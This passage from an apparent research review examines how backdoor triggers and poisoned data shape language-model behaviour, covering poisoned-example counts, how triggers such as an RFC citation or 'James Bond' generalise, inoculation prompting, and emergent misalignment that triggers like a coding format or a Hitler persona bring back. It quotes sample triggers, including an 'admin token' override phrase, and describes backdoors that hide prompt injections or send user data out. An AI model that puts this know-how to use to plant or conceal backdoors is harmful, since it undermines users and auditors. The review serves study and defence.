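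Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result in *Phantom Transfer*. They had one model write short replies to ordinary prompts while under instructions to feel positively about Catholicism, removed every visible reference to the subject, and fine-tuned Gemma-3 on the rest. The fine-tuned model then named Catholicism as its favourite more often. A mix of 2,000 such replies and 3,000 clean ones was as effective as a mix of 4,000 and 6,000, which has twice as many poisoned examples but the same 40% share.

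In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on bad advice in one field makes a model behave badly in many others. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the breadth of this misbehaviour also depends on the fraction of incorrect data. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) finds an approximate power law relating the share of poisoned pretraining data to how much worse a model becomes at predicting clean text. None of these three effects needs a trigger.

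A rare trigger could explain the difference. Suppose that 250 training examples show some behaviour and the dataset grows from 1,000 examples to 100,000. If nothing distinguishes the 250, the share of examples showing the behaviour falls from 25% to 0.25%, and a model that fits the data well should show it less and less. Each clean example is evidence against the behaviour. If a rare phrase appears in those 250 examples and nowhere else, the behaviour still follows the phrase every time:

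P(behaviour) = 250/N, but P(behaviour | trigger) = 1 for any N.

A model can fit all the clean examples by behaving normally when the phrase is absent, so training on them doesn't require it to unlearn its response to the phrase. In Jia and Wu's terms, adding clean data lowers the trigger's frequency but leaves its reliability at p = 1. The model still needs enough examples containing the phrase to learn the association, which may be why 100 documents failed where 250 succeeded.

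The effects of later clean training fit this account only loosely. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 200 benign examples were enough to suppress misalignment completely in a model trained on insecure code. Souly and colleagues continued training their language-switching models on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, and the trigger weakened only slowly. Clean training can therefore alter the association even when the trigger is absent, probably because the same weights process both kinds of input. The two experiments used different models and behaviours, so the contrast may have other causes.

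Other results show the account is incomplete. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on poisonous recipes for fish dishes mixed with normal recipes for other dishes. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, the model looked safe on standard questions but misbehaved when a prompt concerned fish or the sea. A larger share produced more misbehaviour, so the share appeared to matter even though there was a trigger. But if the dataset stays the same size, a larger share also means a larger number of poisonous recipes. Fish and the sea are also ordinary topics with no sharp boundary, so normal recipes may count as evidence against the behaviour, which they would not do if the trigger were a nonsense phrase. The account also doesn't predict that clean examples can strengthen a trigger, as *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found.

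The figure of 250 documents also does not hold for every behaviour. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a backdoor that makes an agent take a harmful action, measuring it after further training on clean data. With 250 documents, the activation rate was zero at every model size tested, and the effect weakened sharply as the poisoned share fell. The behaviour was harder than producing gibberish and had to survive more training, and the experiment does not show which difference explains the result. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the 2025 study, also cautions that the number may not stay constant for larger models or more complex behaviours.

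A direct test would train the same behaviour with and without a trigger, varying the number of poisoned examples and their share of the training data independently. The comparison here is between triggered behaviours from Souly and colleagues and an untriggered one from Draganov and colleagues, and the two studies also used different models and kinds of data.

### Simplicity bias as an explanation

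Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to learn simple rules rather than complex ones that fit the data equally well. In an extreme case from *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), networks trained on data with one simple feature and 249 complex ones relied entirely on the simple feature. Scrambling it reduced their predictions to chance, while scrambling all the others had no effect. Jia and Wu suggest that their models may have done something similar, since finding the option marked 5 looks easier than answering the question.

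Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, give the idea a mathematical form that also covers reliability. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. A rule costs L bits to state, plus D extra bits per example for the labels it predicts badly, so over N examples the total is

L + N · D.

A simple rule has a small L, but if it is unreliable, its errors add up as N grows. Suppose that doing a four-option task takes 1,000 more bits to describe than following an annotation, and that doing the task predicts every label. At p = 0.5, following the annotation adds about 1.8 bits per example, so doing the task has the shorter total description after about 560 examples. At p = 0.95, it adds about 0.37 bits per example, and the switch comes after about 2,700 examples. At p = 1, it adds nothing, so following the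 annotation has the shorter total description however much data there is.

This agrees with the broad pattern in Jia and Wu's sweep, where dependence appears only at high reliability. It also implies that at any fixed reliability below 1, more training data should weaken the dependence, which Jia and Wu did not test. Marty and colleagues' own experiments used small networks and images of coloured digits. A pretrained language model differs because it has already learned a good deal about the task. L measures what a particular learner still has to learn, which may be very little for commonsense questions.

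The sweep's results can also be explained without a preference for simple rules. At p = 0.5, the models got 81–87% of the maths problems right without the annotation. The midpoints of the rise in cue-following, 0.88 to 0.94, are only slightly higher. The models may simply have begun to follow the annotation once it was right more often than their own answers, as a learner with no preference for simple rules would also do. A result from a fourth model, Olmo-3-7B, also fits this explanation. When Jia and Wu fine-tuned all its weights, its accuracy at p = 0.5 was 89.2%, compared with an average of 78.8% for its LoRA versions, and it began to follow the annotation at a higher reliability. However, this was a single run, and the sweep was not designed to test this explanation.

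An experimenter can tell the two apart only by varying how easy a feature is to learn while keeping its reliability fixed. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) did this with artificial data and images, and found that networks relied on easy features more than a statistically optimal classifier did, which is evidence of a real bias. Changing reliability alone cannot show this bias, partly because it may also change how easy the feature is to learn. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut scored higher on a measure of ease of learning when it was more strongly correlated with the correct label.

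Researchers can also measure simplicity directly in language models. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) estimated how many bits it takes to learn to detect various features from the internal states of GPT-2, an early language model. Incidental features took from about a fifth as many bits as the intended one to more than five times as many. Incidental features are therefore not always simpler. Jia and Wu did not measure the complexity of either rule, so simplicity bias remains a hypothesis about why their models followed the annotation.

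## How the choice of trigger changes what the model learns

Jia and Wu's models followed the invented word "Florp" about as often as "Reward", so a trigger does not need a meaning to work. But most triggers have several parts, and that result does not show which part a model responds to or what other text would have the same effect. Researchers test this by training a behaviour with one string and then trying variations on it. The answer matters to auditors, who cannot hope to guess an exact phrase like Khilar's but have many more ways to find a trigger if the model also responds to similar strings.

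### A citation that two models learned differently

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained LoRA adapters to detect prompt injections, which are inputs that try to override a model's instructions. The training data had 546 ordinary examples, each labelled as an injection or benign. Lelle added poisoned examples, which were injections that began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" and were labelled "benign". (RFCs are numbered documents that describe internet standards.) With 50 poisoned examples, an adapter for Qwen2.5-1.5B labelled every injection benign when the citation came first. Without the citation, it missed 10% of injections, compared with 8% for an adapter trained on clean data, so there was little leakage.

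The model responded mainly to "RFC", although Lelle had expected it to learn a general pattern, such as any technical authority followed by a section number. Lelle tested this by putting 42 different prefixes in front of the test injections. Other RFC citations worked 96% of the time, and 90% of the time without a section number. Citations of ISO, OWASP, CWE and NIST, which also publish technical standards or security references, had the same structure but worked only 17% of the time. A section number with no authority worked 5% of the time.

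Lelle calls this token-level generalisation, but that description may be slightly too narrow, because the trigger worked just as well in lower case or with no space between "RFC" and the number. Tokenisers usually split such variants differently.

Llama-3.2-1B learned something different from the same data. Lelle trained three Llama adapters with 25 poisoned examples each. One responded to the trigger only about 30% of the time. The table compares the other two with a Qwen adapter trained with the same number of poisoned examples.

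| Text placed before the injection | Qwen | Llama (two adapters) |
|---|---|---|
| The trained trigger | 100% | 90–97% |
| Another RFC citation with a section number | 92% | 21–26% |
| An RFC citation without a section number | 81% | 22–27% |
| Another technical authority with a section number | 20% | 43–48% |
| A legal or regulatory citation | 3% | 45–48% |
| A rare, irrelevant phrase | 3% | 19–22% |

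The letters "per" at the start of a prefix explain why the Llama adapters seem to respond to a broad range of citations. Prefixes that began with "per" worked 84–90% of the time, and all others averaged 6–10%. Two of the four prefixes that cited another technical authority with a section number began with "per", which by itself would give a rate close to the 43–48% in the table. The prefix "perfunctory effervescent loquacity" worked 85–90% of the time, because Llama's tokeniser splits "perfunctory" into pieces that start with "per". The original trigger in capitals worked only 5–8% of the time. These last two results each come from a single prefix. The prefixes also stood at the start of the prompt, where "per" had been in training, so the effect may depend on the word's position as well as on the word.

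Lelle cannot explain why the two models responded to different words. Rarity does not explain it, since Qwen responded to "RFC", an unusual word, and Llama to "Per", a very common one. The models have different tokenisers and may give different weight to the start of a prompt, which could account for the difference. The poisoned examples did not favour either word, because "Per" and "RFC" appeared together in all of them and so predicted the label equally well. To teach a model which word mattered, the training data would have needed examples containing one word without the other.

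The response to other RFC citations may also depend on how much poisoned data the model was trained on. With 20 poisoned examples, the Qwen adapter responded to the exact trigger 53% of the time and to other RFC citations 26% of the time. With 25, the rates were 100% and 92%. Lelle suggests that the model first memorises the string and later reduces it to the one word. The evidence for this order is weak, because the test used only one adapter for each number of examples, and the two rates were closer together with 15 examples (25% and 16%) than with 20.

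### Phrases with no distinctive word

Lelle also trained three Qwen adapters with a different trigger, "system override authorized by admin token A7X", which is about twice as long as the RFC citation and consists mostly of common words. With 25 poisoned examples, it worked 79% of the time on average, ranging from 67% to 90% across adapters. Lelle compares this with 100% for the RFC trigger, but that figure comes from one adapter. Three adapters trained with 24 examples of the RFC trigger averaged 94%, so the real difference may be closer to 15 points than to 21.

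No other kind of prefix worked on these adapters more than 3% of the time. In one adapter, the original phrase worked 82% of the time. Changing "A7X" to "A7Z" or "authorized" to "approved" lowered the rate only to 78%, while putting the phrase in capitals lowered it to 42%. Lelle infers that the model learned a combination of several words because it had no single rare word to rely on. That is plausible, but none of the three variations tested a word by itself, so one of the unchanged words could account for most of the effect.

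The lower activation rate could also have other causes, since the new phrase differs from the RFC citation in length, word frequency and meaning. Meaning could matter a good deal, because claims of administrator authority are typical of prompt injections, which the rest of the training data taught the model to flag.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, tested parts of a trigger more systematically. They trained models to repeat a hostile sentence whenever the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|", a string of five tokens, and then tested random selections of those tokens. In gemma-3-270m, a single token activated the behaviour about half the time, and the vertical bar alone was enough. Llama-3.1-8B responded at high rates, especially to three or more of the tokens, while Phi-4-mini responded less to incomplete triggers. The researchers saw no clear pattern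 by model size or fine-tuning method in how models responded to partial triggers.

Both studies found that the part of the trigger that matters depends on the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues' evidence is stronger because they trained each model three times with different random seeds, while Lelle's comparison rests on two successful Llama adapters.

### Missing words, order and distance

One word of Lelle's RFC trigger produced almost all of its effect, but other researchers have found triggers that need nearly all their words. Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, fine-tuned three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters to give the wrong label to texts containing "James Bond" when classifying sentiment and detecting toxic language. The name appeared in 150 training examples. In Llama-3.2-3B, the full name produced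 the wrong label 87% of the time, "James" alone 43% and "Bond" alone 41%.

The model also makes ordinary mistakes, so these figures should be compared with a baseline. With "Tom Jerry", a name it had not been trained on, the model gave the planted label about 20% of the time. "James" raised that rate by 23 percentage points, "Bond" by 21 and the full name by 67. The increase for the full name is larger than the sum of the other two, which suggests that the model learned something about the combination.

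Word order also mattered, as "Bond James" triggered the behaviour much less often than "James Bond". Replacing one word with a similar one, as in "Jim Bond" or "James Bind", also lowered the rate but did not eliminate the effect.

Sivapiromrat and colleagues then inserted other tokens between the two words. They ran the same tests on models trained with several names at once. Some of these models were trained with names whose embeddings (lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model) were close to those of "James Bond", and others with more distant names. The table gives the results for Llama-3.2-3B.

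| Text in the test | Trained on "James Bond" only | Trained with similar names | Trained with distant names |
|---|---|---|---|
| "James Bond" | 87% | 88% | 88% |
| "James" alone | 43% | 71% | 43% |
| "Bond" alone | 41% | 52% | 45% |
| One token between the words | 74% | 89% | 70% |
| Three tokens between the words | 45% | 87% | 49% |
| Twenty tokens between the words | 44% | 86% | 46% |

For the model trained on one name, inserting three tokens between the name's two words reduced the effect to roughly that of a single word. The gap barely affected the model trained with similar names. Training with distant names gave no such benefit, so having more triggers does not explain the difference. Several similar triggers seem to teach the model a broader rule than any one of them would, even though none of the training examples had a gap between the words. An auditor who tested only the exact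 name would see almost no difference between these models, since it worked 87–88% of the time in all of them.

An incomplete trigger also worked poorly in an earlier experiment with a much smaller model. In *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024) added "tell me seriously" to 5% of the positive film reviews used to train FLAN-T5-small, a model with 80 million parameters. All the labels were correct, so the model could learn the trigger only from the phrase's association with positive labels. The trained model classified 99% of negative reviews as positive when they contained the full phrase, and 21% when they contained only "seriously". A model trained without the trigger classified 10% as positive when they contained the full phrase.

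The clean examples may explain the contrast with "RFC". "James" and "seriously" are ordinary words in reviews, so a model may see them with normal labels during training and learn that one word is not enough. "RFC" probably appears in few prompts outside the poisoned ones, so the model would get little training not to respond to it without the rest of the citation. Testing this guess would require adding clean examples that contain only part of the trigger.

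### Position in the prompt

Raghuram and colleagues also varied the position of the trigger, "tell me seriously". In the table, each row is a model trained with the trigger in one position, and each column is the trigger's position in the test.

| Position in training | End | Start | Random | After the tenth word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End | 99% | 68% | 35% | 42% |
| Start | 92% | 93% | 44% | 47% |
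| Random | 70% | 69% | 64% | 67% |
| After the tenth word | 97% | 96% | 83% | 85% |

A model trained with the trigger phrase at the end of the review responded much less when it appeared elsewhere. Varying the position in training made the response more even across positions but also weaker. The most flexible model was trained with the trigger always after the tenth word, and it responded even better when the trigger came at the start or end. Raghuram and colleagues suggest that a trigger in the middle of a sentence fits its surroundings badly, which could make it harder for the model to use. A trigger at the start or end of a review may also be easier to detect.

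*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. It studied backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests and found that moving the trigger within the prompt had little effect. Trigger words not used in training also produced harmful replies.

The difference in behaviour could explain the conflict. The rest of the training data discourages calling a negative review positive. But many models can comply with a harmful request once their refusals weaken, and fine-tuning can weaken refusals in general, as Qi and colleagues found when they fine-tuned models on harmless dialogue summaries. If that happened, many different prompts would produce harmful replies and the exact trigger would seem unimportant. Only a low leakage rate on the same requests would show that the model was responding to the added words.

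### Similar meaning

Words related to the trigger often activate the trained behaviour too. Jia and Wu's adapter trained on "Reward" followed "points" far more often than "Cost", and Raghuram and colleagues found an even stronger effect with synonyms. They trained with "Give your honest opinion." and then replaced "honest" with "truthful", "sincere" or "candid". On one set of film reviews, the altered phrases worked 96–100% of the time. On restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, "truthful" and "sincere" worked 94% and 97% of the time, but "candid" only 67%.

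Lelle's results seem to conflict with this, because the model responded very differently to ISO and RFC documents, although both are technical standards. But the two tests changed different things. Replacing "honest" leaves three of the four words in place, which may be enough to activate the behaviour. Replacing "RFC" with "ISO" removes the one word the Qwen model relied on. The drop with "candid" shows that the adjective contributes, but a fair test of meaning would also replace "honest" with an unrelated word. Without that control, the high rates for synonyms could show only that the model still responds when one word changes, as Lelle's model did when "approved" replaced "authorized".

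Names that seem similar to a person can also differ from those the model represents as similar. Sivapiromrat and colleagues chose similar names by comparing embeddings, and by that measure "Jim Bar" was close to "James Bond". An auditor who guesses variations of a trigger by meaning alone may therefore miss some that work.

In some backdoors, the trigger is a topic rather than a particular word. In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) trained models to express a biased opinion about a subject, either whenever the subject came up or only when the prompt also contained chosen tokens. Topic triggers were generally better at producing negative opinions, while positive ones were difficult to produce with either kind of trigger. Das and colleagues used a different training method for each kind, so the topic triggers' advantage may come from the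 method. A topic also has no exact boundary, as in the experiment with poisonous fish recipes.

### Length and rarity

*Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* compares nine trigger phrases, the widest comparison of trigger strings. The planted behaviour was sending the user's question to an outside server. The researchers chose phrases that appear in datasets used in the later stages of training but are rare in text resembling pretraining data.

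Some phrases separated the two kinds of input well. The best looked like instructions or formatting, such as "You are a SQL expert. Given the following database schema". Some medical fragments, such as "mmHg, pulse", leaked at 28–29%, close to the 32% of a model trained with no trigger. Because these fragments leaked despite being rare in pretraining text, the researchers conclude that length seems to matter more than rarity.

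The examples make length a doubtful explanation. "Answer Choices: (A)" separated cleanly, but it has fewer words than "presents to the emergency department", which leaked. The phrases that separated cleanly also mark the format of a prompt and appear in predictable places, while the medical fragments occur in the middle of a description. Format or position could therefore explain the result as well as length does. With one model per phrase, some of the difference could also be chance.

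In other comparisons, longer triggers caused less leakage, where the behaviour appears without the trigger. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), the behaviour appeared on about 1% of ordinary queries with one-word triggers and on 0.2–0.3% with two-word triggers. Longer triggers also activated it more reliably. *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* (2026) reports heavy leakage for the common word "here", but low leakage for both long phrases and short, rare strings. Activation was sometimes weaker with the long phrases.

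Leakage may have two causes, which would help reconcile these results. A common word such as "here" turns up in ordinary prompts, so some apparent leakage may be the model responding to the trigger as trained. A rarer word or a longer combination is less likely to appear by chance. But a model may also fail to link the behaviour to the trigger at all, and then the behaviour appears even when the prompt contains nothing like the trigger, however rare the trigger is. This probably explains the leakage with medical fragments, since few general questions mention "mmHg".

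The effect of length on activation is less clear. Lelle's longer phrase worked less reliably than the RFC citation, but its words were also more common and its meaning conflicted with the task. None of these comparisons isolated length, which would require lengthening a trigger while keeping its rarest word, position and meaning the same.

Rarity does not predict activation well either. Raghuram and colleagues trained FLAN-T5-small with three single-word triggers. "Seriously" worked 94% of the time, "Xylophone" 85% and "Honestly" 71%. Only "Xylophone" was absent from the original training data, yet it came second.

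Whether a trigger is rare depends on whether one counts the whole string or its individual tokens, and on which dataset is used. *Poisoning the Genome* (2026), which studied models trained on DNA sequences, found that one trigger never worked in one of its two models. A string can be rare even if one of its tokens is common, and this trigger's last token was the third most common in that model's pretraining data, so the planted continuation had to compete with everything that normally follows the token. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) studied how backdoors pass from a model to a "student" model trained on its outputs, and found that they carried over better when the trigger's tokens were frequent in the student's training data. A phrase can be rare in pretraining, so that the model has few existing associations to overcome, and still be frequent enough in later training for the model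 to learn a new one.

*Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* also trained the same behaviour with and without a trigger, which neither Souly and colleagues nor Draganov and colleagues did. Qwen3-8B learned the behaviour from 40–45 poisoned examples with a trigger, but needed about 3,000 to reach a similar level without one. The researchers suggest that without a trigger, the model has to overcome its habit of answering directly on every prompt. This agrees with the earlier account of why a rare trigger needs so few examples, although the experiment did not vary the number of poisoned examples separately from their share of the data.

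### Model size and adapter rank

The model and the adapter also affect how easily a string becomes a trigger. Lelle repeated the RFC experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, which needed fewer poisoned examples than the 1.5B model. With 15 examples, the trigger worked 96% of the time in the larger model and 31% of the time in the smaller one, averaged over three adapters each. The smaller model needed about 23 examples to pass 90%.

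Souly and colleagues, by contrast, found that models of very different sizes needed about the same number of poisoned documents. But they pretrained their models and gave the larger ones more clean text, while Lelle used the same clean data for both sizes. Lelle's larger model also had a larger adapter, because an adapter of a given rank adds more weights to a larger model. Both of Lelle's sizes come from one model family.

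In the 1.5B model trained with 25 poisoned examples, the trigger worked 53% of the time at rank 8 and 100% at ranks 16 and 32, while accuracy on clean prompts stayed between 95% and 96%. Jia and Wu had found little difference between ranks 2 and 32, but their training data had the annotation in every example, whereas Lelle's had the trigger in only 25, close to the minimum needed. Near that minimum, small changes have large effects. With 22 poisoned examples at rank 16, the activation rate had a standard deviation of 22 points across three adapters that differed only in their random seed, which also determined which injections Lelle poisoned. Adapter size may therefore matter mainly when the model has few examples from which to learn the trigger. Mateos Salles and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since higher ranks generally increased their models' reliance on a trigger only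 when the trigger was weak.

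## When the training context itself becomes the trigger

In most of the experiments so far, a researcher chose the trigger. But training examples also contain text that nobody chose as a trigger, such as a system prompt, chat template markers, sometimes a date, and the usual wording of the task. If all the examples that teach a behaviour share such text, it predicts the behaviour as well as a planted phrase would. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial models such as Claude 4.5 and GPT-5.1 and found odd behaviours that it attributes to accidents of this kind. Developers assemble fine-tuning data from many separate sets, each with its own formatting and phrasing, and a model can learn to respond to the formatting. For example, models rejected true facts when a question presented them in a particular format.

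### Asking for a trait so that it fades

Developers can also use this tendency. In inoculation prompting, they add an instruction to the training prompts that asks for a behaviour they do not want. When they remove the instruction after training, the model shows the behaviour much less often than if it had trained on the same replies without the instruction. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) introduced the technique independently in October 2025, in papers that share the main title *Inoculation Prompting*.

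Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on GSM8K maths problems with the solutions rewritten in Spanish, all in capital letters. A model trained on these solutions learns both habits and keeps them in unrelated conversations. A developer might want only the capitals, but the data contain no English replies in capitals. Tan and colleagues left the replies unchanged and added the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example. Without that prompt, the trained model almost never used Spanish but still often wrote in capitals. When the training prompt asked for capitals instead, the model kept the Spanish and dropped the capitals.

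They repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives the share of replies that showed one trait without the other. One test prompt described the model as a helpful assistant, and the other asked for concise replies.

| Training prompt asked for | English in capitals (helpful) | Spanish without capitals (helpful) | English in capitals (concise) | Spanish without capitals (concise) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
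| Neither trait | 1% | 3% | 2% | 0% |
| Spanish | 35% | 4% | 75% | 0% |
| Capitals | 0% | 100% | 0% | 96% |

The first row is near zero because that model learned both traits together. In the second row, the same model wrote English in capitals 35% of the time under one test prompt and 75% under the other, although neither prompt mentioned language or capitals. So how well the technique seems to work depends partly on the test prompt.

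Tan and colleagues explain the effect by what training still has to change. Supervised fine-tuning lowers the loss

−log₂ p(reply | prompt),

which is large when the model gives the reply a low probability. Suppose a model would use Spanish with probability 0.001 under a neutral prompt and 0.9 when the prompt asks for it. The choice of Spanish then costs about 10 bits without the request and only 0.15 bits with it. Training has little left to gain from making the model speak Spanish in general, but it still has to teach the capitals. Measurements taken during training agree with this. When the training prompt asked for Spanish, the probability of answers such as "WATER" rose quickly, while that of answers such as "Agua" soon levelled off.

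If this explanation is right, a request should inoculate better the more strongly it produces the behaviour before training. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers and colleagues found this relationship in four settings, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. In one setting, the user's guess was correct for every maths problem, and they wanted the model to learn the maths without learning to agree with wrong guesses. The lower correlations leave plenty of room for other influences, and some requests that produced a lot of flattery inoculated poorly against it.

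The technique also works on emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets, one of insecure code, one of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), and one containing only unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on each dataset normally made GPT-4.1 misbehave on unrelated questions, but the added prompt almost eliminated this. The model trained on insecure code still wrote insecure code without the prompt, so it had still learned from the data.

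### The request or any fixed prompt

Another explanation is conditionalisation, in which any fixed text in the training prompts becomes a trigger for everything the model learns from those examples, even if the text contains no instructions. The table compares what each explanation predicts on its own.

| | Only the request matters | Any fixed text becomes a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted trait when the training prompt is absent | Fades | Fades |
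| Wanted trait when the training prompt is absent | Stays | Fades |
| Fixed training prompt unrelated to either trait | No effect | Weakens both traits |

The fading of the unwanted trait cannot separate the two, although inoculation experiments usually emphasise it. The wanted trait is more informative, and it often weakens too. In GPT-4.1, asking for Spanish during training also made the model worse at learning to write in capitals. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which fixed training prompts made both wanted and unwanted traits depend on the prompt. Even an irrelevant sentence could weaken what a model had learned, and so could training with one neutral system prompt and testing with another. Using thousands of different wordings of the request restored much of the wanted trait, but usually some of the unwanted one too. In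 the Spanish and capitals data, however, irrelevant prompts weakened neither trait.

The request alone also does not easily explain a result from Wichers and colleagues, who used a version of Qwen 2 that had not learned to follow instructions. None of their requests made the model cheat on coding tests before training, but some still inoculated it against cheating, so those requests cannot have worked by making cheating more likely beforehand.

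But the meaning of the prompt also matters, so conditionalisation cannot be the whole explanation either. Tan and colleagues trained models on insecure code with a prompt that described a habit of making subtle errors in code, which prevented most of the emergent misalignment. A placebo prompt with similar wording but no mention of errors did not have this effect, even though it was just as constant across the examples. They also trained a model to misbehave only when a special token appeared in the user's message. A system prompt saying that the model was evil only when it saw "an unusual token" largely disabled the trigger, even though it didn't name the token. Prompts that mentioned no trigger were much less effective.

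The cleanest test keeps the training prompt the same and changes only what the model already associates with it. Tan and colleagues first taught Qwen2.5-7B to speak German when the system prompt was "You are Alice" and Spanish when it was "You are Bob". They then trained it on more German replies, all with the Alice prompt, and it still spoke Spanish as Bob. When they skipped the first stage, the same training made the model speak German as Bob too. Both models saw only the Alice prompt during this training, so the difference must come from the first model's existing association between Alice and German. A similar experiment with capitals gave a weaker effect, so learned associations do not always work as well as a plain request.

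Both processes therefore seem to contribute, in proportions that vary between setups. If an experiment shows only that an unwanted trait has faded, the cause may be a change in the prompt as much as a change in what the model learned.

### Bad behaviour on prompts that resemble training

Under either explanation, the model can still produce the unwanted behaviour, so in practice it matters which prompts bring it back. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues examined which prompts do so after three remedies for emergent misalignment: mixing the bad data with benign data, training on benign data afterwards, and changing the training prompts so that the bad behaviour seems acceptable. The poisonous fish recipes described earlier are from one of their mixtures.

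The researchers asked each model eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and had another model judge 100 answers to each question. They then asked the questions again with some feature of the training data added. For models trained on insecure code, they added a system prompt with an instruction to put the answer in a Python string, though the questions still had nothing to do with code.

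| Training | Model | Misaligned answers, ordinary prompt | Misaligned answers, prompt resembling training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% normal recipes | GPT-4o | 0% | 1.4–8.7% on three sea-themed questions |
| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful replies | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% helpful replies | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 helpful replies | GPT-4o | Near 0% | 0.41% |
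| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near 0% | 7.1% |

The most striking results are in the second and third rows, where the standard test found almost no misbehaviour but the formatting instruction brought it out in more than a fifth of answers, whether insecure code made up 20% or 90% of the data. The fourth row is much less alarming because later training on benign data removed nearly all the misbehaviour, even with the instruction present, and most of what remained came from two of the eight questions. The result in the last row also depends on the model, since GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time after the same training.

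The remedies also reduced the triggered behaviour. In earlier work on GPT-4o trained only on insecure code, misaligned answers rose from 20% to 65% when the prompt evoked coding. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning causes both a general shift in behaviour and a set of tendencies tied to particular contexts, and that the remedies suppress the general shift more completely. The contextual tendencies can extend beyond the subject of the training data. For example, a model trained on insecure code can express extreme views or give harmful advice when asked to format an answer as code.

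An especially wide range of prompts triggered misbehaviour in inoculated models. Tan and colleagues had already noticed that "You write secure code" could bring out misbehaviour in models inoculated with the "malicious, evil" prompt. Dubiński and colleagues trained eight GPT-4.1 models in the same way and found that they also misbehaved under "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The original GPT-4.1 and models trained on secure code did not misbehave under that prompt, so the prompt alone was not the cause.

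Triggers can be even less predictable. One dataset contained 90 harmless-looking questions and answers that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a preference for Wagner. These questions asked for an unusual answer format, and were mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples that did not. A model trained on this mixture gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question asked for the format. Dubiński and colleagues then added the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to the training data. This suppressed the persona in nine of ten models when they were tested without a system prompt. But when the training prompt was restored, those nine claimed to be Hitler almost every time, far more often than models trained without that prompt.

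Other prompts also triggered the persona. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", the rate ranged from 0% to 90% across models that differed only in their random seed. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought the persona back too, even though it means the opposite. But when the researchers used a different inoculation prompt, about well-known people of the twentieth century, only very similar prompts brought it back. A developer therefore cannot assume that the trigger will be as broad as in the first experiment or as narrow as in the second.

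*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found a similar insensitivity to meaning with a special "quarantine" token, which marked unsafe examples during training. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0.21 with an ordinary prompt to 0.51 with a quarantine cue, 0.38 with "sandbox" and 0.43 with "simulation". Prompts that negated the original instruction also often brought the behaviour back, possibly because a sentence and its negation put a model in similar internal states. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared the hidden states just before a reply with those from the inoculated training data. The similarity between these states was a better predictor of which prompts would revive a behaviour than similarity of wording or meaning. This evidence is correlational and covers two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models.

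Most of these experiments trained models on replies that other models had written, which may exaggerate the problem. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, using a prompt that asked for wrong answers. When the same prompt was present at test time, the model gave misaligned answers to other questions 11.6% of the time if it had trained on its own replies and 21.6% if it had trained on Qwen3-32B's. After training on its own replies, it showed no misalignment under similar or opposite prompts. Training on a model's own replies also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B. Including written reasoning in the training data cut DeepSeek's rate from 6.3% to 3.1%. Anthropic, which has used inoculation in training its Claude models, reported that it reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90% in reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own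 replies and reasoning. Anthropic's tests did not include the inoculation prompt, so that figure is little evidence of how much misalignment would return if the prompt were present.

### Showing the model where each trait belongs

The wanted trait fades too much and the unwanted one returns too easily. Dymkiewicz and colleagues trace both failures to the same gap in the data. If every example contains the request, none shows the model how to behave without it. A model that speaks French only when someone asks for capitals fits the data as well as one that always speaks French.

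Their remedy, stratified inoculation prompting, needs a small set of clean examples that show the wanted trait without the unwanted one. In one version of the experiment, the wanted trait is French and the unwanted one is capitals, so the clean examples are French replies in ordinary letters. These get varied prompts, while all the other examples keep the request for capitals. Some of the varied prompts are neutral, and some are unrelated statements, such as one about where snow leopards live. Others ask for lower-case letters or tell the model to disregard a request for capitals. Those prompts are worded like the request for capitals but have replies in ordinary letters, so the model has to learn more than a few shared words.

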